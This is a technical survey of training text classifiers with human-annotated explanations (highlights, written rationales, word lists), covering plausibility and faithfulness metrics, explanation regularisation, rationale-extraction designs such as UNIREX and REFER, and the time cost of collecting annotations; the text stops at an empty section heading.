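# Training text classifiers on human-annotated explanations: methods, costs, and whether the explanations match the model's decisions

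## What is a human-annotated explanation, and why train on one?

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories. A classifier might mark a film review as positive or negative, or a social media post as hateful, offensive or normal. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. People called annotators read thousands of texts and give each a label, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its output matches those labels as closely as possible. A human-annotated explanation is an annotator's reason for choosing a label, which the annotator can also supply. They may mark a few words in the text or write a sentence.

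*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of such explanations and identifies three uses for them: extra supervision for a classifier, training material for models that explain their own predictions, and a standard against which to compare the explanations that models produce. The first two uses are distinct, and experiments are needed to tell whether a classifier trained on human reasons also decides for those reasons and reports them accurately.

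### What a label leaves open

A label carries much less information than the text it describes. In the film review dataset used in much of this work, the average review is 774 words long, and its label is one of two values. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, described the problem as credit assignment: the algorithm has to work out which of a review's many features account for its label. Their classifier recorded whether each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks appeared in a review. With enough reviews, an algorithm can discount a word like "camera" because it appears as often in praise as in complaint, but with few reviews, many words will occur mostly with one label by chance.

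More labels do not always stop a classifier from relying on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, largely by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Every label in its training data could have been correct, and more posts from the same source would only have reinforced the cue. The paper also cites a result on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair still chose the correct label out of three 67% of the time.

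Zaidan and colleagues proposed having annotators mark the reasons for a label as well as the label itself. In positive reviews, annotators highlighted words and phrases that would persuade someone to see the film ("the romance was enchanting"). In negative reviews, they highlighted those that would put someone off. The researchers then trained the classifier to be less confident about a review when a highlighted phrase was removed. The highlights contained much of the evidence but not all of it, so there was good reason to keep the rest of the text. Classifiers trained on reviews without the highlighted phrases did worse than those trained on whole reviews, and classifiers trained on the highlighted phrases alone did worse still.

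They mainly hoped that, in some situations, annotators' time would be better spent giving reasons than labeling more texts. Researchers now have other aims too. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) lists better results on out-of-domain tests (texts from a different source than the training texts), less reliance on spurious cues, and better explanations from the model itself.

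### Highlights, written explanations and word lists

In one of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to "waste any more words on it". The table shows what an annotator could contribute. The highlights are from Wiegreffe and Marasović, but the written explanation and the word list are invented for illustration.

| Form | For this review |
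|---|---|
| Label | negative |
| Highlight, minimal | extraordinarily horrendous |
| Highlight, exhaustive | extraordinarily horrendous; waste any more words on it |
| Written explanation | The reviewer thinks the film is terrible and not worth discussing further. |
| Word list for the whole task | horrendous, tedious, badly: negative; enchanting, funny: positive |

A highlight is the set of words in a text that an annotator marks as the reason for the label. Researchers often call it an extractive rationale, though some avoid "rationale" when a model produces the words, because the term implies human-like intent. How much an annotator marks depends heavily on the instructions. Zaidan and colleagues asked for enough phrases to be convincing and told annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, while other projects ask for every relevant word. Both results are called highlights,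 but a minimal one and an exhaustive one for the same review can differ as much as the two in the table.

A written explanation, or free-text rationale, is a reason in the annotator's own sentences. Unlike a highlight, it can contain information absent from the text. In one pair of sentences from the e-SNLI dataset, a racing dog runs on a track in the first and around his yard in the second, and the label is contradiction. Highlighting "track" and "yard" would leave out the fact that connects them, which the annotator wrote out: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Written explanations add less for film reviews, where the text already contains most of what justifies the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović also include structured explanations, such as chains of facts, but these are used mainly in question answering.

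Word lists are older and coarser than highlights. Instead of explaining one label, the annotator marks a word as relevant to the task wherever it occurs. Zaidan and colleagues contrasted their highlights with earlier work of this kind by Raghavan and colleagues (2005), and pointed out that highlighting doesn't require annotators to judge a word outside a particular document. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows why context matters: "I had great expectations, but this was not a great movie". Only the second "great" is part of the reason for a negative label, and only together with "not", but a word list has a single entry for both. Because that entry covers every text in the dataset, though, a list is a quick way to state what is true of the task in general.

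### The main datasets

Five names recur in the experiments.

- Movies is a set of 2,000 positive and negative film reviews; one of the 2007 authors highlighted 1,800 of them.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains film review snippets of about 19 words. Its crowd workers rated the sentiment of individual phrases, and Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, converted those ratings into highlights by rule.
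- e-SNLI has about 569,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, each with highlights and at least one written explanation.
- HateXplain, from Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, each with labels from three annotators, and highlights for the posts that a majority found hateful or offensive.
- ERASER, from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, is a collection of seven existing datasets, Movies and e-SNLI among them, in one format and with one set of scores.

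The amount of text highlighted differs across these datasets. Highlights cover about 11% of the words in Movies and 35% in SST. In HateXplain, normal posts have no highlights, because a post is labeled normal when it contains nothing objectionable.

### Attribution and attention

An annotator can point at the words that mattered, but for a neural network, researchers have to estimate them. They use an attribution, which gives each input word a score estimating how much it influenced the classifier's output. Hartmann and Sonntag write a human highlight in the same form, as a sequence of L numbers for a text of L words, usually 1 for a marked word and 0 for the rest. Researchers can then compare the two and add a penalty during training when they differ, which is the idea behind explanation regularisation.

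There are several ways to compute an attribution. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed very slightly. LIME, a widely used alternative, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. Both work on classifiers that were not designed to provide explanations, although gradient methods require access to the classifier's internals.

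A third option is to read off the attention weights, which many networks compute anyway. Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *From outputs to insights*, set out the calculation for a simple text classifier. The network first turns each word i into a vector hᵢ that also reflects the words around it. It then computes

uᵢ = tanh(W hᵢ + b)

αᵢ = exp(uᵢ · c) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · c)

where training sets the values of W, b and c. The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The network multiplies each vector by its weight, adds up the results, and bases its prediction on that sum. So a word with a weight of 0.4 contributes far more to the sum than one with 0.01, and it is natural to read the weights as importance.

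That reading is disputed. DeYoung and colleagues say the problem likely arises because each vector already contains information from other words before the weights are applied. A large weight on "film" may therefore reflect information about "horrendous" stored in the vector for "film". Mendez Guzman and colleagues report that attention weights often fail to correlate with other attributions for the same prediction. Researchers must also choose which weights to read in BERT, the encoder model that many of these studies use. The standard version has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights in each, and Mathew and colleagues took theirs from the last layer.

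### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used to decide. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that convincingly supports the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Most published plausibility results measure only how closely an explanation matches the reasons people give. Researchers seldom ask readers whether they find it convincing.

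An explanation can easily have one property without the other. Suppose somebody uses highlights from human annotators to train a second model to explain the outputs of the classifier that separated Christian from atheist posts by their headers. The second model would probably learn to mark words like "gospel" and "prayer". Readers would find these explanations sensible and wrongly believe that the classifier relied on those words, when it actually relied on "Posting" and "Host". Jacovi and Goldberg use this type of system, an added text generator trained on human explanations, as an example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. They also warn that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason, may be worse off than a judge who sees no reason.

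Human approval of an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They add that researchers should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and human reasons for the correct label don't explain why a model chose the wrong one. They don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

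### Scoring a match with human highlights

Most plausibility scores are based on F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's selections that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct items that the model selected) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Token F1 applies this word by word. For example, if an attribution method selects "is extraordinarily horrendous" in the review above and the human highlight is the minimal one, two of the three selected words are in the highlight, so precision is 0.67. Both highlighted words were selected, so recall is 1 and token F1 is 0.80.

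Overlap F1, or IoU F1 for "intersection over union", compares whole phrases and allows small differences at their edges. The overlap of two phrases is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either. DeYoung and colleagues count a selected phrase as a match if its overlap with any human-annotated phrase exceeds 0.5, and then calculate F1 over matches. In the example, the overlap is 2/3, so the selection matches and scores 1.

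The same selection scores lower against the exhaustive highlight, which has eight words in two phrases. Token F1 drops to 0.36 and overlap F1 to 0.67, although the classifier and the attribution have not changed. A low plausibility score may therefore be due to the annotation instructions.

Macro-F1 has a similar name but evaluates the predicted labels, not the explanations. It averages the F1 scores of all categories with equal weight, so a classifier cannot score well by neglecting a rare category.

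### Scoring faithfulness by deletion

The two common faithfulness scores compare the classifier's output before and after a deletion. Write p(full text) for the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label. Then, in the version that DeYoung and colleagues use,

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

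Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.60 without the highlighted words and 0.85 on the highlighted words alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the words, 0.30, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those words, 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the classifier was using something in the deleted text. Sufficiency is better when it is lower, which often confuses people, and Carton and colleagues reverse the scale so that the same example scores 0.95. The highlighted words can come from an annotator or from an attribution. With an attribution, the researcher keeps only the top-scoring words, such as the top five in HateXplain, which is about as many as people marked in that dataset.

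These scores make it possible to measure the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues applied several attribution methods to one classifier, a BERT model with a recurrent network on top. They measured agreement with human highlights using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the words that people marked receive the highest attribution scores. They averaged comprehensiveness over deletions of 1% to 50% of the words.

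| Attribution on Movies | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Excluding the random baseline, the methods rank in opposite order in the two columns, so the method that best matched human highlights chose the words that mattered least to the classifier. This pattern does not hold on e-SNLI, where LIME came first on both measures.

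Deleting words creates a problem for both scores. The remaining text is often ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data, so part of a fall in probability may come from the strange input rather than the lost evidence. Zaidan and colleagues foresaw a related problem in 2007 and suggested replacing words with a neutral placeholder. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tried both deletion and placeholders on four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) and got similar sufficiency scores.

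Kamp and colleagues also found that classifiers generally did better on the texts with the highest sufficiency scores. If a low score showed that the human highlight was informative, the classifiers should have done best on the texts with low scores. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mostly reflects the effect of the surrounding words, and they propose renaming it "contextual impact".

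The classifier's default guess also distorts the scores. On Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks, Carton and colleagues used a model that predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. An empty highlight on a harmless comment therefore scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency on their reversed scale. They correct for this by dividing the highlight's gain in probability over the empty text by the full text's gain. In the worked example, if the classifier gives 0.40 to "negative" on an empty text, the highlight recovers 0.45 of a possible 0.50, or 90%. If it gives 0.80, the highlight recovers only half. The uncorrected sufficiency is 0.05 in both cases. Even human highlights do poorly on the uncorrected measure when the classifier is strong. In five of six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, than for much simpler and less accurate models.

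## How does a highlight become a training signal?

Comprehensiveness measures how much a trained classifier's confidence drops when the highlighted words are deleted. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues had already made such a drop a condition of training. Their classifier was simple enough that this condition directly changed how it made decisions. A word's contribution is much harder to measure in a neural network, and later methods differ mainly in what they use to approximate it.

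### Contrast documents

The 2007 classifier was a linear support vector machine with one weight for each word or punctuation mark. It scored a review by adding up the weights of those that appeared in it. The score is w·x, where w holds the weights and x records which words and punctuation marks are present. Training kept the weights small while pushing the score of every positive review to at least 1 and that of every negative review to at most −1, with a penalty for each review that missed its target.

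To use a highlight, the researchers deleted it from the review x, which left a contrast document v. They made a separate contrast document for each highlighted phrase. For a positive review, they then required

w·x − w·v ≥ μ

where μ is a margin that they tuned on held-out reviews. (For a negative review, the score has to rise by μ instead.) The classifier may still call v positive, but it has to be less sure of v than of x.

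This looks like a new kind of training problem, but it isn't. The left side equals w·(x − v), so dividing by μ gives

w·(x − v)/μ ≥ 1

which is the condition that the machine already imposes on every positive review. The researchers could therefore add (x − v)/μ to the training set as if it were one more positive review, and run ordinary software. They gave these pseudo-examples their own penalty for falling short, so that a doubtful highlight could count for less than a label. They also had to switch off the constant that a support vector machine adds to every score, because it is the same for x and v and cancels out.

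The classifier only records whether a word is present. If the highlight is "the romance was enchanting", and "the" and "was" also occur elsewhere in the review, those two words are in both x and v and disappear from the difference. This leaves a tiny positive example made up of "romance" and "enchanting", where credit assignment is far easier than in a review of 774 words. But if the reviewer uses "enchanting" again outside the highlight, that word disappears from the difference too, and the classifier learns nothing about it from deleting the highlight.

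Adding highlights to 1,600 training reviews raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. With highlights on only half of the training reviews, accuracy was 91.7%. Each figure is an average over nine overlapping training sets. One of the three authors made all the highlights, about 8.5 per review, so the experiment could not show how well the method works with other people's highlights.

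Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, collected highlights from more annotators and replaced the contrast documents with a model of how people highlight. For each training document, they multiplied two probabilities:

p(label | text, θ) × p(highlights | text, label, θ, φ)

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights and φ for the annotator's habits. The second probability is high when the annotator marked words to which θ gives a large weight in favor of the label. Training maximizes the product, so it can favor weights that fit the labels slightly worse but explain the highlights better. The habits in φ account for choices that reveal nothing about films, such as a preference for ending a highlight at a punctuation mark. At test time, the classifier uses only the first probability. Accuracy improved for each annotator, and the method used the highlights more effectively than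 the method based on contrast documents.

Because the negative logarithm of a product is a sum of negative logarithms, training by this method minimizes one loss for the labels plus another for the highlights. Explanation regularisation minimizes a loss of the same form.

### The gradient version

Because a neural network has no single weight for each word, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used the input gradient, the slope of the network's output with respect to each input feature. Penalties on the size of these gradients go back to 1992, and the 2017 paper added a way for people to choose which gradients to penalize.

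Their annotations were the reverse of highlights. A mask A contains a 1 for each feature that should not matter and a 0 for every other feature, and the loss for one example is

total loss = classification loss + λ₁ Σ (A_d × g_d)² + λ₂ × (sum of squared parameters)

where g_d is the gradient for feature d, taken on the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The last term is a standard one that keeps the network's parameters small. The middle term is zero if the network ignores small changes in the features that the annotator ruled out.

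The method shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarging those of relevant ones, because a very confident network can have near-zero gradients even for the features that determined its prediction. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be either, whereas an irrelevant feature's gradient should be zero. A researcher who has only ordinary highlights can build the mask of irrelevant features by including everything outside the highlights. This is reasonable for exhaustive highlights but risky for minimal ones, which leave out genuine evidence.

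In the main test, small networks classified images of handwritten digits with a gray patch in one corner. The patch's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified only 55% of the test images correctly. With a penalty on the patch, the same design reached about 96%, matching its accuracy on digits without patches. Ross and colleagues also used the posts about atheism and Christianity, but only to inspect gradients and look for alternative classifiers. Their evidence for human-supplied masks therefore comes from images and tables of measurements, not text.

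They reason that "if explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior", then correcting the explanations should correct the behavior. There is a good case that input gradients meet this condition, since they are the slopes of the function that the network computes, although they only describe the effect of very small changes to the input. The case is weaker for other attributions used in the same way.

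### The joint loss

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, give the general form:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

For each training text, the computer obtains the guided attribution from the current classifier and compares it with the human highlight. The explanation loss measures the mismatch, and λ sets its weight in the total loss. Training then adjusts the classifier to lower that total. Only the training texts need highlights, because the classifier receives just the text at test time.

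Training follows the gradient of the loss, so an attribution used in the loss must be differentiable with respect to the classifier's parameters. It must also be quick to compute, because training recalculates it for every text at every step. LIME is far too slow. In Ross and colleagues' timings on a laptop, LIME took 2.59 seconds to explain one newsgroup post, while the input gradient took about 0.0005 seconds.

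Ferreira and colleagues tried three guides on BigBird-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that accepts long texts.

The simplest attribution method is top-layer attention. Classifiers of this family place a special marker at the start of the text and compute the label from the marker's final vector. Each word's attribution is the attention weight the marker gives it in the last layer, averaged over that layer's sets of weights. Other researchers use slightly different weights. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) guides a single set of weights in one layer, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares the marker's weights with an average over the weights from every position in the text.

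Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all layers. Each layer passes on a position's old vector along with the newly mixed one, so rollout replaces the layer's table of weights A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is a table in which every position attends only to itself. It then multiplies the tables of successive layers. Suppose the marker attends to the position of "hate" in the top layer, and one layer down, that position gives 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to "movie". Averaging changes these shares to 60% and 40%. Rollout therefore assigns "movie" 40% of the weight that passes through that position, while top-layer attention assigns all of it to "hate".

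Input × gradient multiplies the numbers that represent a word by their gradients, which are computed backward through the whole network from the output for the chosen label.

Ferreira and colleagues call top-layer attention a local attribution and the other two global. A classifier can satisfy a local guide by making its last layer attend to the right positions, regardless of what the lower layers have mixed into them. A global guide also constrains the lower layers, which greatly affects whether the classifier comes to rely on the highlighted words.

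### Measuring the mismatch

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) lists six ways to compare an attribution with a highlight. Four are enough to show how much the choice matters. Here, a is the target, â is the attribution and n is the number of words.

absolute error = (1/n) Σ |âᵢ − aᵢ|

squared error = (1/n) Σ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

KL divergence = Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ / âᵢ)

order loss = Σ (min(âᵢ / m − 1, 0))², summed over the highlighted words, where m is the highest score of any other word

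Joshi and colleagues also divide the KL divergence by n. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses the undivided form shown here.

Suppose the text is "I hate this movie" and the annotator highlighted "hate". The target is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the table gives the penalties for three sets of attention weights.

| Attention on I, hate, this, movie | Absolute error | Squared error | KL divergence | Order loss |
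|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 1.20 | 0.063 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.8, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.22 | 0 |

If training moves the attention from the middle row to the bottom row while the classifier's probability for "negative" stays at 0.9, the classification loss stays at −log 0.9, or 0.105. With absolute error and λ = 1, the total loss still falls from 0.405 to 0.205. Attention that matches the highlight more closely lowers the loss, whether or not the classifier also depends more on "hate".

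Order loss is the most lenient of the four. It falls to zero once every highlighted word scores higher than every other word, so it is the same for the middle and bottom rows. Joshi and colleagues recommend it for noisy highlights, in which annotators may have marked some words that don't matter.

The other penalties need a target with exact values, which a highlight doesn't really supply. Attention weights add up to 1, so if an annotator marks "extraordinarily horrendous", Ferreira and colleagues set the target to 0.5 for each word, even though the annotator never said the two words matter equally. For input × gradient, whose scores need not add up to 1, they leave the target at 1 for each word. The hate speech study *X-MuTeST* (January 2026) avoids the division by adding up −log âᵢ over the marked words. In the one-word example, this equals the KL divergence, but the sum grows with the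 number of marked words, so texts with long highlights have more influence on training.

Averaging the error over the words lowers the maximum penalty as the text gets longer. When the attention weights and the target each add up to 1, their absolute differences add up to at most 2, so the mean absolute error over n words is at most 2/n. This limit is 0.5 for the four-word example and about 0.003 for a 774-word film review. With the same λ, a penalty large enough to matter for a short snippet is almost zero for a full review.

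### How strong a penalty, and on which texts

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal in size. In most of their experiments λ was 1,000, and changing it by a factor of ten made little difference. They advise against choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data from the same source. If those data contain the same spurious cue as the training data, the most accurate classifier may well be one that uses the cue.

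Studies of text usually choose the weight of the highlight penalty based on classification performance. Ferreira and colleagues tried 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and kept the value with the lowest classification loss. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* tried nine values from 0.001 to 10 and kept the one with the best F1 on validation data. When matching the highlights makes the labels harder to predict, this method favors label prediction and may select a penalty too weak to have much effect.

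Texts without highlights need separate treatment. In hate speech data, a harmless post has nothing to mark, and attention weights that add up to 1 can never match a target of all zeros. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* therefore applies the penalty only to offensive or hateful posts that have highlights, and the multilingual study applies it only to posts labeled as detrimental. Neither study directly trains the classifier's attention on harmless posts, even though better use of context should prevent some of them from being wrongly flagged.

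### A second output that predicts the highlights

Developers can also train the network to predict the highlights instead of adjusting an attribution. A BERT-like classifier computes a vector for each word and passes the marker's vector to an output layer, or head, that chooses the label. A second head uses each word's vector to estimate the probability that an annotator would have highlighted that word. The two heads share the rest of the network, and training minimizes the sum of their losses. Hartmann and Sonntag describe this as multi-task learning and add that it can also handle written explanations if the second head generates text.

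In this design, changing the explanation while leaving the text alone would not change the prediction. A developer could even remove the highlight head after training, and every predicted label would stay the same. Training on highlights can affect the label only indirectly, by changing the shared part of the network. A network can learn that annotators mark the word "hate" and still choose the label on other grounds.

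Attention weights help determine the label, because the network uses them to combine the vectors it classifies. They still don't fully explain the decision. Input × gradient is calculated to analyze the prediction and plays no part in producing it.

Direct comparisons of the two approaches are rare. Hartmann and Sonntag cite one, by Pruthi and colleagues, in which the highlight head needed more training examples than explanation regularisation and did slightly worse. Kamp and colleagues suggest that results like this may occur because the highlight head does not learn enough from the highlights, or because the label head does not make full use of what the shared network has learned.

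### Passing on only the selected words

Developers can split a classifier in two so that it produces the explanation before the label. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of the words, and a predictor then chooses the label from those words alone. For "I hate this movie", the predictor might receive only "hate". Hartmann and Sonntag trace the design to a 2016 paper by Lei and colleagues, who wanted to make the model more interpretable, not to learn from human explanations. However, human highlights can easily be used as training targets for the selector. Test texts have no highlights, so the predictor uses the words the selector picks.

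In this design, the explanation is the predictor's only input, so a word that the selector left out can't have influenced the predictor. It could still have influenced the selector, though. With the posts about atheism and Christianity, for example, a selector could recognize the class from a word in the message header, then pass on whichever words in the post the predictor associates with that class. The selected words would accurately show what the predictor used, but they would be misleading about how the whole system decided, because they would leave out the header word.

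The selected words may also be only part of the evidence, because the design guarantees sufficiency but not comprehensiveness, as Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) point out in *REFER*. A common remedy is to train a third model, a complement classifier, to predict the label from the remaining words. If it succeeds, the selector has missed some of the evidence. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use a single Transformer for all three roles, which they say avoids the instability that often affects this kind of training. Their model matched human highlights better than earlier models did, without having seen any human highlights during training.

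These systems usually give up some accuracy for their transparency. Part of the reason is that the predictor can't see most of the text, and Zaidan and colleagues had already found that highlighted phrases alone made poor training material. The selection step is also hard to train, because the selection stays the same as scores change and then jumps, which leaves no useful slope for training to follow. A diagram in the Ghasemi Madani and Minervini paper gives the words of "What happens to people playing games?" the scores 0.1, 1.4, −0.3, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and selects the top half: "happens", "people" and "games". If the score of "playing" rises from 0.7 to 0.79, the selection doesn't change. At 0.81, "playing" replaces "games".

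Some developers avoid this problem with reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. FRESH, a system from 2020, trains the selector and the predictor separately. A2R, from 2021, trains the predictor alongside a second predictor that takes the whole text as input.

### UNIREX and REFER

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, didn't want to hide text from the classifier. In their design the classifier reads everything and predicts a label, and an extractor scores the words afterwards. The extractor can be a second language model or an extra head on the classifier. The training loss has four parts:

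total loss = classification loss + α_p × plausibility loss + α_c × comprehensiveness loss + α_s × sufficiency loss

The plausibility loss compares the extractor's scores with human highlights. For the other two additions, the computer takes the extractor's top-scoring words and runs the classifier again, once without those words and once with nothing else. The comprehensiveness loss is

max(0, m − (loss without the words − loss on the full text))

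where both losses are for the correct label. It reaches zero once deleting the words raises the classification loss by at least the margin m. Suppose that the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.60 without the selected words. The classification loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, an increase of about 0.41. With a margin of 0.5, a penalty of roughly 0.09 remains. This is the contrast document of 2007 again, for a neural network, except that the extractor now chooses what to delete.

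Gradients still can't pass through the selection step, so by default the two deletion losses can train the classifier but not the extractor. The extractor learns from human highlights which words to pick, and the classifier then learns to depend on those words. If the two share an encoder, all four losses train it. At test time, the classifier doesn't use the extractor's output, so removing the extractor wouldn't change the label. The deletion losses link the explanation to the label during training by making the classifier's confidence sensitive to the selected words.

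Chan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including Movies, SST and e-SNLI, with BigBird as the language model. They combined task performance, plausibility and faithfulness into a single score, and their best version beat the strongest earlier method by 32.9% on average. But they scored each method relative to the worst and best in the comparison, so the 32.9% depends on which methods they included. They also measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the same quantities the method optimizes.

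Chan and colleagues trained one version with a separate extractor and human highlights but without the deletion losses. Among the methods that learned from highlights, it scored highest for plausibility and task performance and lowest for faithfulness. Teaching an extractor to reproduce human highlights did not, by itself, make the classifier's decisions depend on those highlights.

REFER keeps the same four losses but estimates the missing slope by adjusting the word scores slightly and measuring how the selection changes. The deletion losses can then train the extractor as well as the classifier. This adds a second way to improve faithfulness, because the extractor can learn to select words that the classifier already uses.

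REFER's introduction describes the selected words as the input for the model's prediction. In the equations, however, the classification loss uses the full text, and the selected words appear on their own only in the sufficiency loss. Under the equations, then, the prediction doesn't pass through the explanation, and REFER is closer to UNIREX than to FRESH.

On e-SNLI, with a Transformer encoder as the classifier, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini compared REFER with and without the added losses.

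| REFER on e-SNLI | Without added losses | With added losses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Match with human highlights (token F1) | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Accuracy barely changed, while the explanations became much more human-like and scored better on faithfulness. When the classifier was wrong, the selected words still matched human highlights fairly well, with a token F1 of 0.70, but sufficiency was worse, at 0.16 compared with 0.05 on correct predictions. So the explanations were less reliable where a developer would most want to know what went wrong.

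### Highlights as extra training texts

The simplest method needs no new loss and no change to the classifier. Developers copy each highlight, give it the label of the text it came from, and add it to the training set as a separate short text. The film review from earlier would contribute a second example, "extraordinarily horrendous", labeled negative. With only two words in the example, there is little doubt about which words justify the label, as with the pseudo-examples of 2007. But a pseudo-example contains only what the review lost through the deletion, while the classifier treats a copied highlight as a complete text, even though it may look nothing like the texts the classifier will process in use.

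With this method, the classifier gives no explanation when it makes a prediction, so no explanation could have influenced the prediction. Anyone who wants to know which words mattered has to compute an attribution afterwards, just as for a classifier trained without highlights.

*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) measured how much the high-attention words of classifiers trained on medical reports overlapped with human highlights. The overlap was lowest for classifiers trained on highlights alone and highest for those trained on full reports plus highlights. The researchers also trained classifiers on full reports plus additional labeled reports, with no highlights. Their overlap was about as high as with highlights for one of the two attention mechanisms tested, which weights individual words, but only moderate for the other,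 which weights phrases. Some of the agreement with human reasons that seems to come from highlights may therefore come from having more training data.

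## What does it cost to collect explanations?

One way to measure the cost of an explanation is to count the plain labels the annotator could have produced in the same time. Across the studies that recorded times or prices, this count ranges from less than a tenth of a label to about five labels per explanation.

### Timing four annotators

Zaidan and colleagues timed four people on 150 film reviews. Two were co-authors, timed in a pilot study, and two were paid students, timed under more controlled conditions. Each person labeled 50 reviews, highlighted passages in another 50 whose labels they already had, and did both at once for the remaining 50. Because some reviews are much longer than others, the researchers reported times in minutes per kilobyte (roughly 1,000 characters).

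| Annotator | Highlights per review | Label only (min/KB) | Label and highlights (min/KB) | Plain labels forgone per 1,000 explained reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 5.0 | 0.252 | 0.399 | 580 |
| Student 2 | 10.1 | 0.112 | 0.505 | 3,500 |
| Author 1 | 6.5 | 0.150 | 0.288 | 920 |
| Author 2 | 11.4 | 0.422 | 1.01 | 1,390 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it and leaves out the 1,000 labels that the annotator still provides. Student 2 took 4.5 times as long to label and highlight a review as to only label it, so labeling and highlighting 1,000 reviews would take as long as only labeling 4,500.

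For the other three annotators, highlighting roughly doubled the time. Student 2's increase was so large partly because this student labeled very quickly, taking about 28 seconds per review to Student 1's 62. Student 2 also marked twice as many phrases. Highlighting added 5 to 13 seconds per phrase across the four annotators, so asking for fewer phrases would save money.

Collecting the highlights at the same time as the labels also saves time. Student 1 took 0.396 minutes per kilobyte to highlight reviews that already had labels, almost exactly as long as labeling and highlighting them together. Highlighting while labeling added only 0.147 minutes. Zaidan and colleagues explain that annotators have to read a review and notice some evidence before they can label it, so the only additional work is marking what they noticed. The saving was much smaller for Author 2, whose highlighting took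 0.588 minutes instead of 0.626.

Joshi and colleagues found that combining labeling and highlighting saved no time on the short film review snippets in SST, perhaps because a 19-word snippet takes so little time to read. Their crowd workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a snippet, 110 seconds to highlight one that already had a label, and 263 seconds to do both, slightly longer than the two tasks took separately. At these speeds, highlighting 1,000 snippets while labeling them adds enough time to label about 870 more.

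The absolute times are surprisingly long, given that Student 1 could label an entire review in about a minute. Online timings may include time the worker spent on something else. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), in which 21 people judged chatbot replies, removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds and found that each judgment took just under a minute.

### Highlights at almost no extra cost

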